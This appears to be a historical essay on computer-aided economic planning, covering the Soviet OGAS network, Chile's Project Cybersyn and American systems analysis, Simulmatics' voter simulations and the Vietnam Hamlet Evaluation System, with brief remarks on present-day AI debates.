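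Sharing the army's computers with civilians would have saved a great deal of money, but the army opposed it. Khrushchev saw neither letter. Kitov faced a show trial, was expelled from the Party, and lost his military post, according to Mamali's 2017 review of *How Not to Network a Nation*, Peters's 2016 history of the Soviet networks.

The Academy's 1961 volume nevertheless included a chapter by Kitov that called for "a single automated system of control of the national economy." His offense was therefore probably going over his superiors' heads and proposing that they share their equipment, rather than the idea of a computerized economy.

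### Glushkov's OGAS

Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, took up the idea in 1962. He dictated his memories to his daughter in the last days of his life, and they appear in *Memoires of Victor Glushkov*. He recalled drafting a plan for a national network between 1962 and 1964 at the personal request of Aleksei Kosygin, who became prime minister in 1964. He sent the draft to the government, which made no decision.

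Glushkov's plan became known as OGAS, the All-State Automated System. It had three levels, with one computer center in Moscow, up to 200 regional centers, and up to 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. (*Pioneers of Soviet Computing*, by Glushkov's colleague Boris Malinovsky, instead lists about ten thousand local computer centers at the lowest level.) State plans, not market prices, would still govern the economy, but computers would help planners revise the plans much faster.

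Glushkov told Kosygin that OGAS would be harder to build than the space and nuclear weapons programs put together. He estimated that it would take 15 to 20 years and cost about 20 billion rubles, but would start to pay for itself after five years. He also estimated that the finished system would at least double the size of the economy, though he had little basis for this, since nobody had run a large economy this way.

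Glushkov also wanted to replace paper money with what he called an "electronic receipt." This fit the Marxist expectation that a communist society would do without money. It would also have given the state new knowledge about its citizens, because officials could have looked up every electronic payment, while banknotes are hard to trace. Mamali points out that Glushkov also proposed that the state keep a file on every worker.

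### One factory's output report

An example shows whose power OGAS would have changed. Suppose a factory is supposed to make 10,000 flat irons in a month but makes only 9,200 because it runs short of steel. Without a network, the manager might report 10,000 and hope to catch up later. His ministry wants to meet its own target, so it has little reason to check. To get more steel, the manager relies on a "pusher," a fixer who finds supplies outside the official plan.

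Under OGAS, a factory's report would start at a terminal in the factory. The manager could no longer inflate a figure that came straight from the warehouse, but he could still inflate one he typed in himself, and the false figure would reach Moscow sooner.

The regional center could then compare the report with the factory's steel deliveries and electricity use. Until then, the ministry had largely controlled what outsiders knew about its factories. Now a computer center's staff, who did not work for the ministry, could find the missing 800 irons themselves.

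A program in Moscow would calculate how much steel a factory should get. Officials who used to settle such questions by bargaining would have less to bargain over, and whoever set the program's goals would gain power. The factory's fixer, who obtained supplies through informal deals, might have nothing left to do once the new plan arrived. With electronic payments, officials could also see what the factory's workers earned and bought.

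The manager had something to gain too. According to Peters, Glushkov wanted any user authorized by the center to be able to contact any other user directly, without going through Moscow. The manager might then have found spare steel at a factory belonging to another ministry. OGAS would therefore have given some power to both the people who ran it and the factories. The ministries in between would have lost power at almost every step, but the network could not work without their data.

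### The economists' rival program

The Central Economic Mathematical Institute opened in Moscow in 1963 to develop a computerized system for managing the national economy. Its director, Nikolai Fedorenko, was at first one of Glushkov's main allies, but many of its economists came to favor a different approach. They wanted planners in Moscow to calculate shadow prices and let managers respond to them, so that the planners would need to know much less about each factory.

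Gerovitch's *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (Baltic Worlds, 2009) shows that the institute had almost nothing to work with. Its staff shared a few rooms and had no computer until 1967, when they received a slow, unreliable Ural-14B and installed it in a local high school. The institute's first "network" consisted of this machine and a better one in Leningrad. In the mid-1960s, its economists asked the Ministry of Defense to open the military's own network to civilian use, much as Kitov had proposed. The ministry replied that it got all the money it asked for while the economists got none, and "if we cooperate, neither of us will get any money." The institute soon gave up on the network and concentrated on mathematical models.

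Glushkov also had to compete with economists who wanted to give factories more freedom to pursue profit, an idea the government partly adopted in 1965. He later complained that they had told Kosygin their reform would cost no more than the paper for the decree, a strong argument when his network was expected to cost 20 billion rubles.

### The Politburo's decision in October 1970

Glushkov presented OGAS to the Politburo, the Party's highest governing body, on October 1, 1970. Brezhnev and Kosygin had promised to support him, according to the New East Digital Archive, but neither came to the meeting. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, spoke about a poultry farm where a machine switched the lights on and off and played music when a hen laid an egg. Egg production had gone up, and he implied that the country needed simple machines like this more than it needed a national network. In Peters's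 account, he also wanted to keep a rival agency, the Central Statistical Administration, from gaining control of OGAS.

The dispute was over whether OGAS should have a powerful state committee that could overrule ministries, as the space and nuclear programs each did. Glushkov wanted one, but Malinovsky writes that the Politburo refused. In *How Not to Network a Nation*, Peters describes the project as "neither fully rejected nor approved." Both accounts can be true, because the government kept paying for computers but never created an authority that could make the ministries connect them.

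Other leaders were openly scornful. Andrei Kirilenko, a senior Party official, told Glushkov that he could raise a factory's output by 5 percent just by making a speech to the workers, more than the 2 percent Glushkov was offering. When Glushkov returned to Kiev, the head of the Ukrainian Communist Party told him to stop promoting OGAS and instead build computer systems for individual factories.

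### What the ministries built instead

Glushkov's institute was already doing this. It had designed systems for a television factory in Lvov and a radio factory in Kuntsevo, near Moscow, and made the designs general enough for similar factories to reuse. Glushkov estimated that this took 25 to 30 times as much initial work as designing a system for one factory.

He then obtained orders for nine ministries to base 600 systems on the Kuntsevo design. Only the Ministry of Machine Building really followed them, because it had started late and had no system of its own to protect. It equipped at least 50 large factories and quickly caught up with the others. Most of the other ministries put the Kuntsevo name on their own systems and carried on as before.

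During the 1970s the government introduced computers into management on a huge scale, but each ministry built a separate system that could not work with the others. Gerovitch explains in Nautilus that ministries did not want to share their information or decision-making power. A ministry was also much harder to overrule if nobody else could read its figures. Some factories and local offices benefited from the new planning programs, as Gilbey (2016) notes in another review of Peters's book, but the benefits stayed local.

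Gerovitch reports that the number of documents circulating in the Soviet economy each year rose from about 4 billion in the early 1970s to about 800 billion by the mid-1980s, or 3,000 for every citizen. The increase is so large that the two counts probably used different definitions of a document. A factory manager who wanted to produce a flat iron needed more than 60 signatures. Computers had made reports easier to produce, but officials kept their power to refuse approval.

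### Why the network was never built

Gerovitch's explanation is political. He wrote in a 2008 article, quoted in *A lost cyber utopia* (2020), that the reformers hoped to change the government with "a technological tool whose uses the government itself defined." They needed permission, money and data from the officials whose power they wanted to reduce. Those officials welcomed computers but used them to run the existing bureaucracy.

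Peters puts more weight on competition within the state. In *How Not to Network a Nation*, an extract published in e-flux Conversations, he writes that "the capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists." He argues that Soviet ministries and officials fought over resources with no effective rules. American researchers worked together, with public money, to build ARPANET, a network of research computers that began operating in 1969.

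The two accounts largely overlap but disagree about how much control the leaders had over the ministries. The Kuntsevo episode supports Peters's view that they had less, because most of the nine ministries given orders complied in name only. However, the leaders had overcome the same rivalries to build rockets and bombs. They knew how to force ministries to cooperate and chose not to do it for OGAS in 1970, which is closer to Gerovitch's view.

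A simpler explanation is that Soviet technology was not good enough. Lithuania had only nine computers in 1968. Soviet industry then spent years copying IBM's System/360, which was already out of date, and fell further behind. Even Malinovsky, who admired Glushkov, concedes that the plan was premature.

This explains why nobody could have built all of OGAS in 1970, but not why the Soviet Union failed to build a small civilian network and expand it. The BESM-6, a Soviet computer from 1968, outperformed all but the most powerful Western machines, according to *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2*, and the Soviet military was building its own network. ARPANET started with only four computers. Incompatible equipment was not a uniquely Soviet problem, as Gilbey points out that Western commercial networks used competing standards until the 1980s. But Western companies did not need a single network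 to make the whole economy work, as OGAS did.

Malinovsky believes OGAS could have saved the Soviet economy, but a faster network would not have solved the problems of false reports and choosing the plan's goals. Chile's government tried a much smaller system for state-owned industry in the early 1970s, under very different conditions.

### The American alarm of 1962

American officials took the Soviet plans more seriously than the Soviet government did. A CIA task force on Soviet cybernetics concluded that computers might raise Soviet productivity enough to disrupt world markets. On October 15, 1962, the task force's head, John Ford, was explaining the threat to Attorney General Robert Kennedy and other officials when news arrived of Soviet missiles in Cuba.

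Five days after the missile crisis, Arthur Schlesinger Jr., an adviser to President Kennedy, warned the attorney general that self-teaching computers might control whole groups of Soviet industries by 1970. If America went on neglecting cybernetics, he wrote, "we are finished." Like the Soviet enthusiasts, he believed computers could let a state steer its entire economy by feedback, but he dreaded it.

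What Schlesinger warned of had not happened by 1970, the date he gave. As Gerovitch explains in Baltic Worlds, the CIA had mistaken the scientists' enthusiasm for government policy. In 1964 its analysts reported that architects were drawing up plans for a national information center in Moscow, but the institute responsible for developing the system had no building of its own and no computer. In 1966 the analysts counted 350 Soviet computer centers that might become part of a network, though most such centers had a single computer and no connection to any other.

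The president's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set up a panel of experts, who were much calmer. One of them, the economist Kenneth Arrow, thought that Soviet mathematical planning went no further than what American corporations were already doing. He said the Soviets had collected a lot of economic data, but nobody had worked out how to use it. When Wiesner visited the Soviet Union in 1964, he could find only one modern automated factory, a champagne bottling plant.

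Herbert Simon, an AI researcher who worked with the panel, later admitted that its members had been tempted to say the danger was real, because that would have brought American AI research all the money it could use. Instead, they called the CIA's report a fairy story. The Defense Department's research agency still funded AI generously from 1963, although Gerovitch does not show that the Soviet scare was the reason. The agency later built ARPANET so that research groups could share their computers.

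## Steering by feedback: Project Cybersyn in Chile

Chile had far fewer computers than the Soviet Union, and its socialist government wanted to use them differently. Salvador Allende won the presidency in 1970 on a promise to make Chile socialist while keeping its elections, constitution and free press. By the end of 1971 the state had taken over more than 150 companies, including twelve of the twenty largest, according to the historian Eden Medina's *Rethinking algorithmic regulation* (2015). The government had little experience running companies, and Project Cybersyn was meant to help it keep track of them without giving them daily orders.

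The idea came from Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer with a senior post at CORFO, the state development agency. In July 1971 he wrote to Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who applied cybernetics to companies, and Beer arrived in Santiago that November. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2006) is the main account of what followed. The government had replaced the old managers with appointees called interventors, and the parties in Allende's coalition divided these posts equally among themselves, regardless of the talent each had. Some interventors were unqualified or corrupt, and some workers ignored any manager from a rival party.

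### Beer's viable system model

Beer started from the idea that no central office can deal with everything that may happen in a large organization. He called the number of different states a system can be in its "variety." A factory that reports five figures, each of which can be low, normal or high, has 3^5 = 243 possible states. A hundred such factories together have 243^100 possible states, a number with 239 digits, so no ministry could prepare a response to each one. But if every factory handles its own 243 states and asks for help only when it fails, the ministry's job is manageable.

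His viable system model describes how to divide the work. Its five parts are loosely based on the human nervous system, and he believed every organization able to survive contains them in some form. In a state textile company, the mills do the work and manage their own affairs (System 1). A reporting channel carries figures between the mills and up to head office (System 2), where a director of operations keeps the mills running together (System 3). A development office plans for the future (System 4), a job nobody did in most Chilean state companies. The chief executive decides the company's direction and how much it should produce (System 5).

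The same structure repeats at every level. The mill is a viable system inside the company, the company is one inside the textile industry, and the industry is one inside the national economy. Each unit passes upward only the problems it cannot solve.

Beer hoped this would allow planning without a command economy. Soviet planners tried to tell each factory what to make and what supplies it would get. In Beer's design, the government would set general goals and hear about a factory only when it was in serious trouble. Higher levels could still overrule lower ones, and Beer accepted that one division must sometimes lose out for the good of the others.

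Allende had trained as a pathologist and followed the biology easily. According to Beer, the president insisted that the system be "decentralising, worker-participative, and anti-bureaucratic." Beer had reserved System 5, at the top of the diagram, for the president. When he reached it, Allende leaned back and said, "At last, *el pueblo*" (the people). Admirers of the project like this story, but the remark can also be worrying. Allende often equated his own leadership with rule by the people, and a president who does that may see little need to protect factories from his own control.

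### A coal figure on its way to Santiago

The system was meant to track figures such as the coal stock at a state cement factory. Engineers from Santiago would first visit the factory, draw a flowchart of its operations and choose about five figures to watch. They would set a normal range for each figure and a time limit for the factory to correct a problem by itself. One figure was usually the share of workers absent that day, which the team used as a measure of "social unease."

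The factory would then send its figures to CORFO once a day by telex, a machine for sending typed messages over a telecommunications line. From there they went to the National Computer Center, which could spare the project only one mainframe.

The project's software, Cyberstride, had to identify which changes mattered. Flagging every reading outside a normal range would have caused too many false alarms. If a hundred factories each reported five figures a day, even a range containing 99 percent of ordinary readings would produce about five false alarms daily. Cyberstride therefore used a new statistical method that compared several explanations for an odd reading, such as a brief anomaly, a lasting shift to a new level or the start of a trend.

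Suppose the coal stock is normally about 100 tons and drops to 80. After that one reading, a brief anomaly and a lasting shift may look equally likely. The next day the stock is 81 tons. If a reading like that is nine times as likely after a lasting shift as after a brief anomaly, the probability of a lasting shift rises from 50 to 90 percent, and the program issues a warning.

At first only the interventor would receive the alert. If the stock was still low when the factory's time limit expired, the staff would alert the CORFO committee for that industry, then CORFO's general management, and finally its most senior officials. Beer called setting these time limits "designing freedom." Officials in Santiago would in effect run the factory if the limit was very short, but the kilns could go cold before anyone outside knew about the coal shortage if it was very long.

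In practice, Cybersyn's warnings could arrive late. A passage quoted in *Beer's ideas* describes a cement-factory manager who noticed that he was about to run short of coal and traveled to the mine to sort it out. Several days later, Cybersyn warned him of a possible coal shortage. In *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* (2022), Raúl Espejo, who directed the project in Chile, recalls a delay of a few days and says the team called this "almost real time." Their first mainframe had sometimes taken more than 48 hours to process the data. Managers who already knew about their problems had little reason to keep sending figures, and the staff had to keep reminding them.

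The factory also lost its head start in receiving the results, though accounts differ on whether it was notified at all. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office sent its results to the telex room at CORFO without notifying the interventors. In Medina's later book, *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, which Cosma Shalizi quotes in his notes on it, *Project Cybersyn* (2022), the staff alerted the factory, the telex room and Espejo "all at the same time."

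### Which parts worked

The telex network was the most successful of Cybersyn's four parts. The state telecommunications company had 400 telex machines in storage, which the previous government had bought but never installed, so the team could start without spending scarce foreign currency. The government came to use the network every day. By May 1973 the system included, to some degree, 26.7 percent of the nationalized companies, and those companies earned half of the sector's revenue. These figures come from Allende's message to Congress, so they may rest on a loose definition of inclusion.

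A temporary version of Cyberstride, written by the consulting firm Arthur Andersen in London, produced its first printout on March 21, 1972, four months after Beer's arrival. Chilean engineers were to write the permanent version, which required a separate study of every nationalized company. They got the software running, but Shalizi judges that delays made it a complete flop at its main purpose, catching problems early.

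The economic simulator, CHECO, was meant to let officials try out a policy on a model of the economy before adopting it, but it never got past the experimental stage. A team led by Ron Anderton built it in England. When its results did not match national statistics in a test, the designers blamed outdated data. Shalizi found no sign in Medina's book that any official ever consulted it.

The best-known part of Cybersyn is its operations room, which photographs show with seven futuristic chairs facing one another in a circle of screens. The team finished a prototype in Santiago in late December 1972, but it never went into regular service. The screens showed slides and were not connected to a computer, and graphic designers drew every chart by hand. Each chair had large buttons instead of a keyboard, partly because Beer assumed that the men sitting there would not know how to type. He wanted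 to remove "the girl between themselves and the machinery," and he also hoped the buttons would make the room suitable for workers' committees.

### The strike of October 1972

In October 1972 an association of 40,000 truckers stopped work to protest a planned state trucking company. Shopkeepers, bank clerks and professional associations joined them, and the strike threatened to bring down the government. Flores set up a command center at CORFO with 20 telex machines. *Project Cybersyn*, an extract from Medina's book, reports Beer's estimate that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. Officials used it to find out which roads were open and where fuel and raw materials were running short, and then directed the trucks they still had. An energy official at CORFO credited the network with coordinating 200 trucks run by government loyalists.

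People did this work by sending each other telex messages. Shalizi finds no evidence that Cyberstride or any cybernetic principle played a part, and the operations room was not finished. He adds that telegrams would have worked as well, and that the telex's main advantage over the telephone was that it left a written record.

The network did not defeat the strike, which ended in a political settlement that brought three senior military officers into Allende's cabinet. The telexes probably gave his government, which was close to collapse, more time and a stronger bargaining position. After the strike, CORFO also used them to compile a daily report on production and transport for the president. Its figures were several days old, whereas national statistics had previously taken about six months. This improvement required little more than a telex network and some clerks.

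Truckers struck again in August 1973. The network again showed the government which trucks and roads it could use, but the network could not protect the drivers. By mid-August, 20 people had died in the violence.

Beer and Flores drew opposite conclusions from the October strike. Flores, whom Allende made economy minister soon afterward, decided that no information system could fix inflation, hoarding or the lack of foreign credit, or prevent a coup. Beer wanted to extend cybernetics to the whole of government. He had already proposed installing meters in a sample of homes so people could signal their pleasure or displeasure while watching a politician on television, though the project never got beyond a few prototypes.

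### The dispute over control in 1973

News of Cybersyn reached the public in early 1973, and much of the reaction was hostile. The Chilean newsmagazine *Ercilla* ran an article about "Mr. Beer's Big Brother," and the right-wing *Qué Pasa* told its readers that the government was controlling them by computer. In Britain, *New Scientist* and the radical magazine *Science for People* both called the system too centralized. Herb Grosch, an American computing expert, wrote to *New Scientist*, "I call the whole concept beastly." He also did not believe that Beer's team could have built it in a few months.

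The critics had a reasonable case. Every figure went to one computer in the capital, and engineers from state agencies decided what counted as normal. Allende had also said of his government, "We are and always shall be in favour of a centralised economy."

Beer replied to the critics that the design decentralized power, since it left each factory alone unless the factory failed to solve its own problem. In a February 1973 lecture he said he was making "the maximum effort towards the devolution of power." He wanted workers to run the system and to build the models of their own factories, because nobody knew a plant better than the people who spent their lives in it.

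Medina's evidence suggests that this hardly happened. The engineers had instructions to work with the workers' committees, but they often talked down to the workers or dealt only with managers. Most workers never learned the system existed. One engineer said that modeling a factory did not involve talking to "the guy who was actually working on the mill," according to a New Yorker article quoted in *cybernetics and planned economies* (2018). Espejo remembers it more favorably, writing that the engineers agreed on the figures with "managers and workers."

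A letter from April 1973 supports Medina. Tomás Kohn, who modeled textile factories for the project, told Beer that he had not met one manager who cared about its central idea. Managers accepted the tools because they made traditional management more effective. "It is not even a halfway revolution," he wrote. At least one factory, the electrical appliance maker MADEMSA, was a partial exception. Its interventor said that employees used the production figures to work out bonuses and found them motivating. But he also headed the National Computer Center, and the factory dropped the project when he left.

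The critics were therefore right about the structure of the system, but they greatly overestimated its power. Officials received warnings from about a quarter of the nationalized companies, and most arrived days late, so they could not have controlled Chile by computer.

### Whether the safeguards could have outlasted Allende

Beer regarded cybernetics as neutral and knew that governments with other aims could use the design. In April 1973 he warned that if a government adopted only some of the tools, they could "become instruments of oppression." That year the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build similar systems.

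A factory's main protection was the time it had before anyone else heard about its problem. The staff were supposed to respect this delay, but no machinery enforced it. Raising Robert Moses's low bridges would have taken years and a fortune, but Medina points out that one telex operator could have undone Cybersyn's safeguard with a short walk. The staff had already stopped observing the delay under a president who wanted decentralization, and a president who did not want it could have ignored the safeguard even more easily.

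In the 1980s a team in Uruguay adapted a later version of Cyberstride to track economic indicators for President Julio María Sanguinetti. Espejo admired the result but complained to its leader that the team had left out the part of Beer's model meant to balance power between the government and companies. Uruguay was a democracy at the time, so this was not a case of oppression, but it shows that a government could use the software for monitoring without adopting the model's protections for autonomy.

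A design in which each factory analyzed and kept its own figures might have lasted longer. A new ruler would have had to order the factories to hand the figures over, and the factories could have stalled or lied. Chile could not do this in 1972 with one mainframe. Shalizi points out that the software would now run on a phone, and that it is no longer obvious why factories would need to share the data. Even then, workers could lose out, because a program containing their knowledge might make them easier to replace if the politics changed. Medina notes that Beer never considered this risk.

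On September 11, 1973, the armed forces overthrew the government, and Allende died in the presidential palace. Officers tried to understand Cybersyn, failed, and dismantled the operations room. So nobody knows whether General Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship would have found the system useful for repression. The coup also ended the training programs for workers before they could have any effect, and before anyone could see whether managers would falsify their figures once those figures mattered.

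Some of Cybersyn's limits were clear before the coup. It could report that a factory was short of coal, but it could not calculate where the coal should come from or whether another factory needed it more. Managers and officials had to work that out. Shalizi concludes that a finished Cybersyn would have been a pioneering dashboard but in no sense a replacement for the market. It therefore did not advance the old argument about socialist calculation.

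### Cybersyn in arguments about AI

Both admirers and opponents of socialism tend to exaggerate what Cybersyn did. *The Tragedy of Stafford Beer* (Munger, 2023) describes Beer as famous for running the project "and thus reforming Chile's economy." FEE's *Could Artificial Intelligence Finally Make Central Planning Work?* (2026), a free-market essay, uses Cybersyn as a warning and says the government wanted a system that could coordinate "the entire national economy." Cybersyn never ran the economy, and its factory network served only state-owned industry. FEE argues more broadly that algorithms still depend on meaningful economic information. That may well be true, but Cybersyn is a poor test of it because the project never tried to do without prices.

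Fernández Salguero more accurately describes Cybersyn as a feedback system in which people made the decisions, not as proof that anyone could optimize a national economy from the center. Medina compares it with "algorithmic regulation," the publisher Tim O'Reilly's 2013 proposal that governments choose an outcome, measure it in real time, let algorithms adjust policy, and check periodically that the algorithms work. She thinks Cybersyn had the first three steps and ran out of time for the last, which is generous given how late the measurements arrived. Her practical advice is more convincing, including her call for privacy protection and for algorithms that the public can inspect. Her 2015 Jacobin article, *The Cybersyn Revolution*, presents the project to general readers as an inspiration for using technology and data differently.

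In *Cyber-socijalizam i lekcije za eru veštačke inteligencije* (Novi magazin, October 2026), Dušan Milićević asks when the computer systems that already coordinate production inside capitalist companies could serve democratic planning. He argues that technology can help people decide what to produce, but that social relations determine the goals.

Beer's model also has a use unrelated to socialism. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) proposes it as a template for advanced AI, with AI models nested inside agents, agents inside platforms, and platforms inside institutions and regulation. The proposal rests on Beer's own argument that no center can process enough information to direct every action in detail. Chile's experience suggests that anyone who builds such a system should check who receives the warnings in practice, since this can differ from the diagram.

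*Other worlds*, the strangest revival, trained language models further on the writings of Allende and Beer, then interviewed the simulated pair about the present. It also had a model write five-year plans beginning in 1973. These plans may help readers imagine a different Chile, but they are not evidence of what Cybersyn would have become, because that depended on managers, workers and generals whose words were not in the training data.

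## Forecasting and expert government in the United States

In the United States, people hoped computers would replace partisan conflict with expert management. Many liberals of the 1950s and 1960s thought the main political questions left were technical, so people with good data and fast machines could answer them better than parties. The best-known statement of this outlook was the sociologist Daniel Bell's *The End of Ideology* (1960), which argued that the great doctrines of the nineteenth century no longer persuaded people, and that Western intellectuals now broadly agreed on a welfare state, a mixed economy and political pluralism. In 1962 President Kennedy told an audience at Yale that the country's economic decisions concerned "the practical management of a modern economy," not a war between ideologies.

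Bell's claim does not imply government by experts, because people who agree that there should be a welfare state can still fight over who pays for it. Bell later expected technical experts to gain influence, but thought politicians would still make the final decisions.

### Systems analysis from RAND to the civilian agencies

The experts' main method was systems analysis, which came from RAND, a research organization that began as an Air Force project in 1946. An analyst states an objective, lists the ways to reach it, estimates what each would cost and achieve, and compares them on a common measure. In the early 1950s Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues at RAND used the method to compare ways of basing American bombers. Overseas bases were closer to Soviet targets, but a surprise attack could destroy the planes on the ground. They found that keeping the bombers in the United States and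 refueling them on the way would achieve more for the same money.

RAND also studied how to get better forecasts out of experts. In its Delphi method, people answer a question separately, see a summary of everyone's answers, and then revise their own. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) tested it on students with questions whose answers were in an almanac, and the groups' estimates usually improved. The experiments provide little evidence about whether the method helps decide what a government ought to aim for, because nobody can look up the answer to that question.

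Robert McNamara, who became defense secretary in 1961, hired RAND economists to apply systems analysis to the Pentagon's budget. President Lyndon Johnson ordered civilian agencies to adopt the same approach in 1965, which exposed the difficulty of choosing what to measure, a problem the bomber study had mostly avoided. Suppose a health department can spend $10 million on either a cancer-screening program or a seat-belt campaign. Screening would prevent 150 deaths among people with about 12 years left to live, while the campaign would prevent 100 deaths among people with about 40 years left. Screening would prevent more deaths, but the campaign would save more years of life, about 4,000 compared with 1,800. A computer can calculate both totals, but somebody has to choose which to use, just as Soviet planners had to choose the weights on bread and cloth.

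Civilian agencies wrote the required studies, but Congress kept voting money under the old headings, and the Nixon administration dropped the requirement in 1971. At the Pentagon, the army, navy and air force hired their own analysts to defend their programs. Budget fights continued, though they were probably better informed.

### How the People Machine sorted voters

Ed Greenfield, an advertising executive and lifelong Democrat, founded the Simulmatics Corporation in 1959 to help his party win elections with computers. The company was the best-known attempt to make politics scientific. Greenfield had watched a computer forecast Dwight Eisenhower's victory on television in 1952 and wanted something similar for the Democrats, according to *The Anti-Democratic Origins of Voter Prediction*, The New Republic's review of the historian Jill Lepore's book on the company, *If Then* (2020).

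Greenfield called the program the People Machine. Its designers, who included the MIT political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, began with about fifty national opinion polls from 1952 to 1958, as the political scientist Kenneth Janda explained in *Computer applications in political science* (1967). The polls covered about 100,000 people, whom the team sorted into 480 types by region, size of town, sex, race, income, religion and party. The types averaged about 200 people each, though some were much larger than others.

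The team then grouped the survey questions into 52 issues, such as McCarthyism and the hydrogen bomb, and recorded how each of the 480 types of voter felt about each one, which produced a table of 24,960 cells. Preparing the punch cards took a long time, but the machine could then answer a question in about 40 minutes, according to Digital Trends.

To simulate a campaign, the team wrote rules for how each type would react. For example, 700 of 1,000 Protestant Democrats might normally vote for their party. If 20 percent of those 700 object to a Catholic president, and the rule is that objectors desert Kennedy once religion dominates the campaign, he loses 140 votes and keeps 560. Another rule would move some Catholic Republicans to Kennedy. The program then estimated each state's result by adding up the types' votes in proportion to their numbers there.

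The polls could show how many people disliked the idea of a Catholic president, but the researchers had to estimate for themselves how many of those people would vote accordingly in November.

### The .82 correlation

In late summer 1960 Pool's team simulated the election on the assumption that Kennedy would address the religious issue directly. Janda reports that the results correlated .82 with Kennedy's actual vote across 32 Northern states. That was a respectable result for a forecast made months before the election from data at least two years old.

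People have since read too much into the .82 correlation. *Mechanistic Models in Computational Social Science* (2015) mistakenly reports it as "82% accuracy." A correlation of .82 means that a straight line through the simulated figures accounts for about two-thirds of the variation between states (.82² ≈ .67). It does not measure whether the overall level is right. If the simulation had given Kennedy ten more points in every state, the correlation would have been the same, but the simulation would have forecast a landslide in an election that was nearly a tie.

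*Election Simulation* (1965), an article on the model, reports Pool's comment to its author that weighting each state by its electoral votes made little difference to either the correlation or the average size of the errors. It also notes that the rule for Protestant Republicans started from the 1956 vote, when Eisenhower won by a landslide, and so had a built-in bias toward Nixon. A larger problem is that many states lean the same way at every election, so copying old results would also produce a good correlation, and the model deserves credit only for any improvement on that.

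Even a perfect fit could not have shown that the advice was good. That would have required comparing the actual campaign, in which Kennedy confronted the religious issue, with a hypothetical one in which he avoided it.

The television networks' computers did worse that year. On election night they forecast a Kennedy landslide, at odds between 5 to 1 and infinity, while the pollster George Gallup came within eight-tenths of a point of the popular vote, according to Time's *The Press Final Returns*.

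### Whether it influenced Kennedy

Simulmatics advised Kennedy that he had already lost most of the votes he would lose because of his religion, and that open bigotry might win him sympathy. *The People Machine* (2018), in The Saturday Evening Post, quotes the company's advice that "it makes no sense to brush the religious issue under the rug." Kennedy confronted the issue in a speech to Protestant ministers in Houston that September, and the company claimed credit for his victory.

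The timing counts against this claim. The political scientist Bruce Altschuler explains that Kennedy needed to win the primary in overwhelmingly Protestant West Virginia to show that a Catholic could be elected. He won it in May, months before the simulation. Lepore found that much of the company's advice repeated what Kennedy's advisers already thought. The reports may have made his staff more confident, but nobody has shown that they changed a decision.

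Much of the company's reputation came from an article by Thomas Morgan in Harper's, which presented the People Machine as the campaign's secret weapon. Newspapers across the country picked up the story of a robot strategist. Morgan had edited the reports the article described, and within months he had a job at Simulmatics and a stake in it, according to Business Standard. GPB's *If Then*, another review of Lepore's book, sets out two views of the company, "effective but sinister" and "ineffective and duplicitous," and describes the evidence as mostly favoring the second. In 1964 the writer Irving Kristol called Simulmatics "a struggling little company," in a passage quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily.

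Republicans soon adopted the Democrats' method. By April 1967 the Republican National Committee was running its own training conference on electronic data processing. Once both parties had computers, neither gained a lasting advantage, and they disagreed as much as before.

### From voters to villagers

Pool also wanted to use simulation in foreign policy. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025) describes his Crisiscom, a program meant to support decisions in international crises. His contacts with McNamara helped Simulmatics win a Pentagon contract in Vietnam, where its staff interviewed villagers, soldiers and former Viet Cong fighters to measure the effect of American efforts to win them over. The Americans in the Saigon office did not learn Vietnamese and barely explained the project to the interpreters they relied on. The Pentagon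 shut the project down in 1967 after allegations of negligence and fraud.

The larger attempt to turn the war into data, the Hamlet Evaluation System, began that year. American advisers reported monthly on every hamlet they could, and the files included population, location, and answers about security, politics and living conditions, according to Ctrl + All's *Hamlet Evaluation System (HAMLA) Files, 1967*. In the original version, an adviser graded each hamlet from E (worst) to A (best) on 18 indicators, and a computer averaged the grades. Officials counted everyone in a hamlet with an overall grade of C or better as relatively secure.

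Small changes in the grades could therefore matter a great deal. If an E scores 1, an A scores 5, and a C requires an average of at least 2.5, a hamlet whose 18 grades add up to 44 averages 2.44 and gets a D. If a slightly more hopeful adviser raises two of those grades by one step each, the average becomes 2.56 and all the hamlet's residents are counted as secure.

Advisers had reasons to give hopeful ratings. Each was responsible for more hamlets than he could visit in a month, so he often relied on the Vietnamese district chief, and both men's superiors expected progress. As with the flat-iron factory under Soviet planning, the people who reported the figures were also judged by them. Donald Travis's *U.S. progress reports for the Vietnam War, 1967-1968* (1990) pairs the hamlet ratings with estimates of enemy strength as the two main measures of progress. The estimates of enemy strength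 were also open to pressure. In 1967 the military command kept its total below 300,000 by leaving out local militia.

At the end of 1967 the system rated about two-thirds of South Vietnamese as living in relatively secure places. Weeks later the Tet Offensive struck across the country. Because the attacks fell mainly on cities and towns, they did not prove the hamlet grades false, but they showed that the two-thirds figure revealed little about what the enemy could do.

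*Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) examined the system for the Army Concept Team in Vietnam, which paid for and directed the work. A later version of the system was meant to reduce the temptation to inflate grades. Advisers answered more factual questions, and a central program turned the answers into grades by rules the advisers did not know. This made it harder to aim for a particular grade, though an adviser could still guess which answers would please.

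Planners also used the grades when choosing where to bomb. In 2018, the economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin compared hamlets whose scores fell just on either side of a rounding threshold. These hamlets were otherwise much alike but faced different amounts of bombing. The economists found that the bombing had backfired by increasing Viet Cong activity.

In an anecdote from 1967, possibly invented, Pentagon staff fed all their data on the Vietnam War into a computer, asked when America would win, and got the answer that it had won in 1965.

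In the United States, Simulmatics tried to predict riots. It forecast violence in Rochester, New York, for about 11 p.m. on July 23, 1967. The New Republic says it is unclear whether a riot took place, but the company insisted that one had and that the police had defused it. Such forecasts are very hard to test if the company can explain a quiet night this way. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) treats this overreach as a warning for researchers who now simulate people with language models, because Simulmatics promised to model everything from buying a dishwasher to fighting an insurgency but could rarely check its predictions. The company went bankrupt in 1970.

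### Manipulators, bureaucrats and punch cards

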